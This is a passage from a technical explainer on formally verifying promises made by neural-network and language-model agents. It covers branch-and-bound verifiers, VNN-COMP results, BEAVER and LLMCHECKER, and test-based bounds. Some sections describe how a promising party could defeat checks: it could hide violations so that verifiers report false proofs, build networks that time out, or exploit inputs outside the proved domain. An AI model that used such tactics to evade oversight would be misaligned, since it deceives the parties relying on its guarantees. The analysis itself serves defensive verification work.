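4. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron, split the domain into the inputs where z ≥ 0 and those where z < 0, and treat each part in the same way.

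The verifier has proved the property once it has proved it for every part. Most verifiers choose the neuron whose split they estimate will raise the bound the most. They could also split the input space, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this suits agents with only a few inputs.

Some promises remain out of reach of the linear bounds described above until the verifier splits. Consider a network with the score

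0.3 + ReLU(2x − 1) − ½ReLU(4x − 2).

The two ReLU terms always cancel, since 4x − 2 is twice 2x − 1, so the score is 0.3 for every x. But the verifier draws a line for each ReLU separately. The second has limits −2 and 2, so its upper line is 2x, and

score ≥ 0.3 + a(2x − 1) − x.

Even the best slope, 1/2, gives only −0.2.

Splitting both neurons produces four cases. When both are on or both are off, the score is exactly 0.3. The other two cases are impossible because 2x − 1 and 4x − 2 always have the same sign. However, a verifier that only sets each ReLU to on or off, without restricting x to match, cannot rule them out. With the first ReLU on and the second off, it computes 0.3 + 2x − 1 = 2x − 0.7 and finds a minimum of −0.7 at x = 0, an input outside that case. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier cannot improve this bound.

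Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such limits is incomplete for exactly this reason. Their verifier uses linear programming to detect impossible cases, but only when the faster method makes no progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the conditions into the limits instead. In the case above, 2x − 1 is at least zero by assumption, so subtracting any non-negative multiple β of it cannot raise the score:

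2x − 0.7 ≥ 2x − 0.7 − β(2x − 1).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.3, which settles the case. The verifier adjusts β the same way it adjusts the slopes, and a poor choice of β can't produce a false proof either.

These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. On the deepest of three image classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested, their verifier took an average of 82 seconds per property, compared with 2,855 for an older verifier based on linear programming, even though it examined about four times as many cases. It ran out of time on 1.6% of properties, compared with 54% for the older verifier.

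### Why exact verification can be hard

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, and in the worst case branch and bound has to examine a large share of them. No known method avoids this for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding exactly whether some input to a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance.

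The argument shows that a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. One can build a network that takes the variables as inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the version that Bollig gives, the network handles the condition "p or q or r" with

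1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For "not r" it uses 1 − r in place of r. It then adds up the results for all k conditions, so the total is k exactly when every condition holds.

Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this. With p = 0.5, for instance, "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" both come out as 1, although they contradict each other. For each variable the network therefore also computes

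ReLU(p − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − p) − 0.5,

which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. (The signing agent contains the same pair of ReLUs, doubled, which is why its score on the domain is lowest at exactly x = 0 and x = 1.) Now take the property "no input makes all these extra outputs zero and the total k". It is true exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies the list. A verifier that quickly settled every such property would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

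In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. For example, Katz and colleagues had argued that one can check a violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but had not ruled out that this input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of on and off neurons as the evidence. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can find an input that causes the violation in polynomial time.

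They also show that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and even when all weights and biases come from a set of one negative number, zero and one positive number. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. The signing agent's network has two ReLUs, so the verifier has at most four patterns to check.

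A wants to know that no violation exists, which is harder to prove than that one does. Bollig points out that proving a property for all inputs is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most experts doubt, some true promises have no short proof of any kind, so B might keep a promise and still have no proof short enough to send A.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as networks grow, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The networks in the argument encode logical puzzles. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. Their method, Reluplex, starts from values that may violate some of the ReLUs and repairs them one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two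 cases only when repairs keep failing. In practice, many of the ReLUs never needed splitting. Albarghouthi explains that earlier methods could end up trying every combination of cases. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound.

Difficulty also varies greatly between properties of a single network. Xu and colleagues tested one image classifier on properties from a benchmark that groups them as easy, medium or hard based on how an older verifier performed. Their verifier settled the easy properties in 12 seconds on average, after about 2,600 cases. The hard ones took 634 seconds and about 97,000 cases on average, and 13% were still unresolved after an hour.

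B can exploit this variation because it chooses both its network and the wording of its promise. If B meant to cheat, it could build a network on which every verifier runs out of time, but it would gain little, since A has no reason to rely on a result of "unknown".

### Outside the input domain

B has proved that its agent cooperates for every temptation from 0 to 1. The formula shows what happens beyond that:

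| Temptation x | Score m when A has signed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Cooperates |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Cooperates |
| 1 | 0.5 | Cooperates |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | Cooperates |
| 1.25 | 0 | Defects |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Defects |

Suppose a rival haulier offers B's company a rush job worth more than anything in its forecasts, and x rises to 1.3. The score falls to −0.1, and the agent leaves A's parcels in the depot. The proof is still correct, because it did not cover x = 1.3. Anyone who can raise the temptation above 1.25 can make the agent defect without contradicting the guarantee.

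A also cannot infer from the proof how the agent behaves just outside the domain. The simpler network with the score 2s − 0.5 − x has the same guarantee, with the same minimum of 0.5, but at x = 1.3 its score is 0.2 and it cooperates.

The limit matters more for promises than for most safety properties. One ACAS Xu property covers encounters in which the intruding aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. An encounter may fall outside those figures by accident, but usually nobody profits from arranging it. In a deal between companies, somebody often profits from creating a situation the proof doesn't cover, and large temptations are what A wants protection against.

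B can often widen the domain with little extra work. On [0, 1.2], the same linear bounds give m ≥ 0.1, so the promise still holds. On [0, 1.5], they give a lower bound of −0.5 at x = 1.5, and running the network on that input confirms the violation. If B offers a proof that only covers inputs up to 1, A should ask what happens at 1.2 and 1.5 and who could cause such inputs.

B could also limit the input itself. If the network replaces x with

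min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

it treats every temptation above 1 as if it were 1, and the promise holds for all x from 0 upwards. B's company then has to turn down the rush job however much it pays. That is a real cost, but a commitment that lapses when breaking it becomes profitable enough would be worth little to A.

Capping x does not restrict the other input, s, and the promise covers only s = 1. If s comes from a program that reports its confidence in A's signature, a reading of 0.8 together with x = 1 gives a score of m = −0.1, and the agent defects. B could prove the promise for all readings from 0.9 to 1, where the lowest score is 0.2. But if someone stops A's signature from arriving, s is 0 and the agent defects at every level of temptation, which its promise allows.

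## How large a network can be verified

The signing agent has two ReLUs, and a useful agent would have far more. The best evidence of what verifiers can handle comes from the annual competition VNN-COMP, last held in Lisbon in July 2026. Its main track tested thirteen verifiers on 3,373 properties of 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, adjustable slopes and case splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the properties (93.8%), proving 1,982 and finding violations of 1,182.

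The competition groups related properties into benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each property, and the limits normally total at most six hours. ACAS Xu has 186 properties, for example, so a verifier gets 116 seconds for each. The winner ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor and 24 GB of graphics memory, which is much less than a company with money at stake could use.

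The best verifier on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, with no bonus for speed. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which may have helped it.

One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for violations and computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 violations, nearly as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties, about a quarter of the winner's total, partly because it entered fewer benchmarks. But an honest promiser needs proofs, and most of the hard proofs seem to require splitting.

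### False proofs

Verifiers sometimes report false properties as proved. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of 50 false properties. The developers of α,β-CROWN designed it and hid the violations so that standard search methods would miss them. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18 as proved.

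Another verifier, NNV, reported that 190 of 200 properties of two image classifiers held, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. Of NNV's 190 results, 19 were wrong when the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to one millionth in checking violations. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

These error rates are serious for a recipient, because a company that wanted to cheat could hide a violation in its network in the same way. A should therefore not take a failed search for violations as evidence that none exist. A could run several verifiers, or ask for a proof that a simpler program can check. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

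### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is the usual measure of a network's size, but it is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The results below are for α,β-CROWN in 2025.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
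| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the table, and the verifier settled every property it was given for that network. But each property concerns only whether small changes to the pixels of one given image can change its label, and some properties allow only a single pixel to change. The verifier also had about 20 minutes per property, compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers.

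The lattice networks combine at most 64 linear functions of two inputs. Their designers stacked separate calculations into one ordinary network so that more verifiers could read it. This filled the weight matrices with zeros, so the network is much simpler than its 67 million parameters suggest. SobolBox, which samples inputs and cannot prove anything, also gave the right answer on all 32 properties.

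The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. The verifier still left more than a third of the properties unsettled. The designers had removed images that were too easy, including those that needed only basic linear bounds, so the verifier's success rate on unselected images would be higher. They did the same for the CIFAR-100 classifiers.

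### What makes a property hard

**Number of inputs and width of the domain.** Splitting the input domain works only when the network has few inputs. If the verifier cuts each input's range into ten parts, two inputs give 100 boxes, five give 100,000, and 30 give 10³⁰. With many inputs, the verifier has to split on neurons instead, so the difficulty depends on how many neurons are unstable.

Both the number of inputs and the width of the domain affect this. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and each input can move by up to ε in either direction. Then z can move by up to

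r = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

and the neuron is unstable if its original value is less than r from zero. Let all the weights be 0.01 and ε be 1/255. If one pixel can change, r is about 0.00004, and nearly every neuron stays on one side of its bend. If 3,072 pixels can change, r is about 0.12.

A larger r also increases the error from each unstable neuron. When z runs from −r to r, the upper line that replaces the ReLU is too high by r/2 at z = 0. Doubling r therefore roughly doubles both the number of unstable neurons and the error from each, so the total error in the first layer grows about fourfold.

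In some benchmarks, each property covers an extremely narrow range of inputs. In MetaRoom, which tests classifiers of indoor objects, the range of camera movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. These networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, more than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, yet α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 properties in 2025.

**Depth.** Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how interval bounds loosen with depth, using a layer that outputs the sum and difference of its two inputs. Two such layers in a row double both numbers. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true outputs after ten layers lie between −32 and 32, but the interval bounds double at every layer and reach −1,024 and 1,024. Linear bounds are exact here because the example has no ReLUs, but in real networks they also loosen with depth.

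**Activation type.** One split removes the error from a ReLU, but a smooth function such as the S-shaped sigmoid is still curved after a split, so the verifier may have to split it many times. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another. The benchmark therefore uses transformers with only two or three layers, and it replaces layer normalisation, a standard component, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training.

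Two networks that compute the same function can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network, without changing its outputs, so that more of its neurons are unstable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of a set that mixed such networks with their originals, and PyRAT settled 35%.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Companies can also make verification easier during training. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built from image classifiers that were trained for provable robustness. For each network, its designer tried to verify 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are three of the networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

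| Network | Change allowed per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The wide network trained for changes of 2/255 is more accurate than the narrower one but was proved robust on fewer images. It may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images, but a recipient could not rely on robustness that hasn't been proved.

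Training for larger changes left fewer cases undecided but greatly reduced accuracy. This trade-off may be much milder for a loading or bidding policy. Recognising photographs is a difficult task with thousands of inputs, whereas a sensible bid may be a fairly simple function of a few numbers. B could also use a lattice network, for which researchers have developed fast specialised verifiers.

### Using several graphics processors

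Verifiers normally keep a network's weights and their own working data on one graphics processor, so its memory limits the size of the network they can verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this data over two processors.

The first technique, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds among processors. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But on deeper networks it has to use interval bounds for some neurons, with the loss of precision described earlier.

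The second, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the processors. They assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before they need it and delete it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, this reduced the memory in use before the calculation by 80 to 90% and peak memory by 34 to 39%.

The peak falls less because every processor still holds all the coefficients. Take a network with d layers of h neurons, and let C be the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. A single processor then stores roughly (d + C)h² numbers. With P processors, each stores roughly

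(d/P + 1 + C)h²,

where the 1 stands for the layer in use. For d = 4 and C = 2, two processors reduce the total from 6h² to 5h², and no number of processors can reduce it below 3h². The measured savings were larger than this simple model predicts, partly because it leaves out other data that a single processor has to store.

With the second technique, the researchers completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 classifiers. They also found that once the verifier starts splitting into cases, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, because each case needs its own slopes. With one slope per neuron in each case, 10,000 neurons and 100,000 cases require 4 GB for the slopes. The 3.8 million parameters of the largest CIFAR-100 classifier take up about 15 MB, however many cases there are. Dividing up the weights therefore helps little with the hard properties, and future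 work would have to divide the slopes or the cases.

### What networks of this size could decide

The delivery network has only three inputs and could easily be smaller than an ACAS Xu network. Verifiers once took seconds to days on each ACAS Xu property, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties within the 116-second limit. Current verifiers can therefore easily check a network that makes a yes-or-no decision from a handful of numbers.

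A policy that sets a price or a bid might need more inputs, such as stock levels, the remaining budget and recent prices. The closest match in the competition is the benchmark of database and video-streaming networks. Some of these networks choose the quality of a video stream, and the properties include monotonicity and limits on prediction errors. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, but the runner-up proved only 120, so A might struggle to check a result with a second, independent verifier.

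The width of the domain is a bigger concern. B's promise to load a parcel "whenever the van is a fifth empty" covers a large range of every input. Most of the competition's proofs over such wide ranges are for networks with six inputs or fewer. One exception is a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, where each input can take any value from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN settled all of these in 2025, although PyRAT proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. This is encouraging, but the networks encode random puzzles rather than trained policies, so it remains uncertain whether a policy with 50 inputs and a wide domain can be verified.

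The results for image classifiers are of little use for promises, however large the network, because they cover only small changes to images that the verifier already has. Suppose B's agent photographs each parcel and promises to accept every undamaged one. B cannot prove this by checking small changes to last year's photographs, because next year's parcels will look different. A proof about future conduct must cover the future inputs, and nobody can write down the set of all photographs of undamaged parcels. Agents that read and write text face a similar problem.

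### More computing power and AI theorem provers

If B rents 100 of the competition's machines for a day instead of using one for 100 seconds, it gets 86,400 times as much computation. When linear bounds are enough without splitting, the time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so B could verify a network about 44 times as wide, provided it fits in memory. But in the worst case, each additional neuron the verifier has to split doubles the number of cases, so the extra computation allows only 16 more splits, while hard properties can involve thousands of unstable neurons.

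Better methods may matter more than better hardware. α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the CIFAR-100 properties in 2025 and 80% in 2026, on the same type of machine and at the same average time per property. The images may have differed between the two years, so the verifier may not account for all of the gain. Its developers also report that a new way of discarding impossible parts of the domain more than halved the running time on some networks used in control systems.

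AI systems can already do some of this work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding assistant Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 properties and, unlike α,β-CROWN, gave no incorrect answers.

An AI theorem prover might find arguments that today's verifiers never try. Suppose a network encodes the puzzle of fitting 11 pigeons into 10 holes, with no two in the same hole. A program that tries the arrangements one by one has to check that the last pigeon doesn't fit in any of the 3,628,800 arrangements of the first ten. A person can see that the puzzle is impossible because 11 is more than 10. The long proof comes from the program's method, and a more skilful prover could avoid it.

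Some true properties probably have no short proof for even a skilled prover to find. It isn't clear how often this happens with trained networks. Training produces millions of irregular weights, and there may be no short argument, like counting the pigeons, that explains why a property holds.

But since B chooses both its network and its wording, an AI system could try thousands of combinations. B would probably benefit more from a system that searches for a good policy with a short proof than from one that searches for a proof about B's existing policy.

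## What can be guaranteed about an agent built on a language model

Verifiers work best on networks that make decisions from a few input numbers, but many companies would rather use a language model, which can read a partner's message and write a reply. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

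### Too many prompts to try

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion prompts a second would need 10⁴¹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that if a verifier can only query the model, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Suppose the verifier skips one prompt and reports that B's agent always keeps its promise. Another agent could give the same answers to every prompt the verifier tried but break the promise on the one it skipped. The verifier would give the same report for that agent, so it isn't sound. Choosing prompts at random helps little. If only one prompt makes the agent break its promise, a verifier that tries a tenth of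 the prompts has a one in ten chance of finding it.

This argument does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because linear bounds cover all of the signing agent's infinitely many possible inputs at once. But such verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) therefore applied them to single layers of models such as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Text also has no natural equivalent of "every temptation from 0 to 1". A model turns each token into a list of numbers, but a box drawn around the lists for all 100,000 tokens would consist mostly of points that correspond to no token, and the model might do anything at those points.

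B can instead reduce the number of prompts. Suppose its software only ever gives the model a fixed form with three blanks, each of which takes one of 100 values, so there are a million possible prompts. If the model has to answer with a single token, "load" or "leave", one run gives the exact probability of each answer to that prompt, and a million runs determine with certainty whether the promise holds. The drawback is that A's agent can no longer explain anything in its own words, which was much of the reason for using a language model.

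Agarwal and colleagues propose converting the model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each token and multiplies the weights of its moves. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for checking such machines. The proposal has three steps:

1. Rewrite the model as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. The proposal covers transformers (the usual design for language models) with a single layer.
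2. Make a table with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each ending, and fill in the network's output for each combination. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states can reproduce the network exactly up to the chosen length. Otherwise it is an approximation.
3. Draw texts from the original model and test statistically whether their distribution is close to the automaton's.

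With beginnings of up to two tokens, the table has about 10¹⁰ rows. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the beginnings, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real language model. Step 3 would also be too lenient for some deals. If the test accepts a distance of ε, the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to any event can differ by up to ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the test could accept an automaton that never breaks the promise in place of a model that breaks it 0.5% of the time, but A can tolerate only 0.2% in the vaccine deal.

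### Bounding the answers to one prompt

Because the software picks tokens at random, even a single prompt can lead to an enormous number of answers. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a verifier that computes limits on the probability that the answer to a given prompt meets a constraint. The constraint can be any program that reads a finished answer and always gives the same verdict on it. BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers:

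1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable item that is still unresolved. If it is a partial answer, run the model once and add a branch for each possible next token. A branch's probability is that of the partial answer times that of the token.
3. If the item is a finished answer, check it against the constraint.
4. Repeat until no unresolved item has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

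At every point,

lower limit = total probability of the finished answers that meet the constraint,

upper limit = 1 − total probability of the finished answers that violate it.

The lower limit counts everything unresolved as a violation and the upper limit counts it as a success, so the true probability always lies between them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable item first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest runs.

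In their worked example, a user asks a toy model for a command that lists all the files in a folder. The constraint forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or mention the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, the tree looks like this after eight runs:

| Answer | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Meets the constraint |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Meets the constraint |
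| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Meets the constraint |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Violates it |
| Eight other items | 0.33 | Unresolved |

The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. BEAVER can narrow this range by also checking partial answers. A partial answer that begins with `rm` or `chmod` already violates the constraint, so BEAVER can stop there, which saves three runs and lowers the upper limit to 0.83.

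Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions designed to provoke a violation. They called a prompt safe if the model's response had at least a 90% probability of meeting the constraint, and risky otherwise. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, with costs averaged over all five.

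| Constraint | Longest answer | Qwen3-4B: safe, risky, undecided | Llama-3.3-70B: safe, risky, undecided | Runs per prompt | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked email address | 16 tokens | 147, 153, 0 | 133, 151, 16 | 19 | 3.5 s |
| No insecure code | 32 tokens | 54, 103, 143 | 25, 155, 120 | 1,139 | 133 s |
| No toxic text | 32 tokens | 142, 54, 104 | 1, 279, 20 | 538 | 123 s |

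Drawing whole answers at random is much less effective. On the toxicity task, a verifier that did this with the same budget certified 34 of Llama's prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 279.

A 90% guarantee would be enough for A if a broken promise left it with a payoff of −10, but not if the payoff were −100. BEAVER is further from the guarantee that the vaccine deal needs. To save time, it discards the least likely tokens and counts them as unresolved. On the code task, these tokens alone made up 2.4% of the probability on average, twelve times the share of broken promises that A can accept in the vaccine deal. More computation narrows the gap between the limits, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the same task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126 and reduced the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15. Short answers are much easier to verify,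 so B should make its agent commit itself in a few tokens.

B also needs access to the model's probabilities to run BEAVER. It can run BEAVER on an open-weight model, but if it rents a model over the internet, only the developer can run it.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is far too long for the tree to cover. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and bounded the answer that followed each one. With one of the two reasoning models they tested, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were safe after some samples and risky after others. A guarantee about such an agent's answer therefore holds only for the specific reasoning that came before it.

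The most important limit for A is that each bound covers only one exact prompt. If A's agent rephrases its request, the bound no longer applies. Small changes can alter the model's output. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that gives only a lower bound on the probability of a bad answer. It searches the tree for bad answers and adds up their probabilities. For one prompt to a small Llama model, random sampling found no bad answers and could only place their probability between 0 and 4.9%, while the search proved that it was at least 6 in 10 million. B could not use a lower bound to show that its agent keeps a promise, although A could use one to show that the agent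 sometimes breaks it.

### Model checking over several tokens

BEAVER judges finished answers. LLMCHECKER, a tool that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, can also check how an answer develops. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a given opening text.
2. Keep the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, or until there are k of them. Put all the others into a single state called "rest", where the text ends.
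3. Repeat this for each token kept, up to a fixed number of tokens. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities.
4. Give each text in the chain a number, such as a score for how positive it is.
5. Use a standard program, Storm, to calculate the probability that the chain satisfies a formula. The formulas use the same operators for time, □ and ◇, as the promises of agents with memory.

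The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters and generated between two and ten tokens.

| Opening text | Model | New tokens | α | States | Time | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Gemma-2B | 5 | 0.8 | 16,913 | 45 min | 0.2% that the text leans towards male terms |
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.8 | 255,085 | 13 h | 3.65% that it does |
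| "The exam was" | Gemma-7B | 4 | 0.9 | 185 | 11 s | 10% that the text is clearly positive |
| "Our story" | Gemma-2B | 10 | 0.6 | 3,906 | 1 min | 1.6% that the text stays easy to read |

These probabilities are exact for the chain but not for the model. The chain may keep as little as 0.8⁵ = 33% of the probability after five tokens with α = 0.8, or 0.6% after ten with α = 0.6. The discarded texts could contain more male terms, so going by the threshold alone, the true figure for Mistral could be from 3.65% to about 70%. BEAVER avoids this problem by adding the probability it discards to its upper limit. A recipient should be especially wary of a result of zero, because a model can score zero by producing no useful text, as Gemma-7B did for both male and female terms.

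LLMCHECKER also checks only one prompt at a time, and changing a single word can change the result. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ", the probability of male terms was much higher than when they used "contestant" or "jock".

### Proofs from an understanding of the model

A proof that covers many prompts at once has to use the network's weights. One approach is to base the proof on the algorithm the network has learned, which is what researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

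The networks attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copied the number they attended to. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. A proof can therefore check just the sequences with at most three different numbers and use them to derive a bound for all the others.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
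| Use the network's structure and ignore order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The bound is weaker because the explanation does not account for everything in the weights, so the proof has to assume that the unexplained part does as much harm as possible. In deeper networks, these worst-case assumptions compound from layer to layer, and the bound can become useless even if the actual errors are small.

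*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. The method has made little progress as a source of guarantees. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such proofs still work only on small models, and that the same is true of a newer method that uses verifiers to find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour.

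In the largest example so far, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves that part of a model the size of GPT-2 correctly chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 fixed prompts and took 67 seconds. But Somani first had to remove the model's normalisation layers and replace some of its attention heads with short programs, so the proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the original. For a similar task with brackets, no small part of the model was exactly right, and Somani had to keep all 144 attention heads. Running the model on each of the 1,280 prompts would also have shown whether it chooses correctly, but the proof also shows that the choice survives small disturbances inside the model.

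Researchers often study a language model through a simpler stand-in network whose neurons represent recognisable features. An inspector might look there for signs that B's agent intends to cheat. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 reduced this limit by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 features most active for a sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under every such replacement.

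*BlockCert* (2025) comes closer to what a recipient needs, because anyone who has the files can check its certificates automatically. Each certificate states how closely an extracted mechanism matches one block of a transformer, but only on particular data. The tasks are also very different from keeping a promise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems.

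### What a clean test record shows

For a large language model that answers free text, B can at present offer little more than test results. Suppose A's company runs B's agent on n test cases and it keeps its promise every time. If it breaks the promise with probability q in each case, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

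q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Nazeri and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version with 0.025 in place of 0.05, which gives 0.12%. The same formula turns the share of broken promises that A can tolerate in each of the earlier deals into a number of clean trials:

| Payoff S if the promise fails | Clean trials needed |
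|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| −10 | 18 |
| −100 | 153 |
| −1000 | 1,501 |

These numbers are modest, and the method works for a model of any size. A can also combine it with BEAVER. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled their 300 prompts at random from a larger set so that they could generalize to all of it. If BEAVER certified all 300 as safe, A could be 95% confident that at most 1% of the larger set was unsafe.

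Testing is weak against rare failures. An agent that breaks its promise in one case in a million would do so at least once in 3,000 trials with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

A would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs, according to *SCARCE* (2026). Rare failures can matter a great deal if one is very expensive. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes an irreversible payment.

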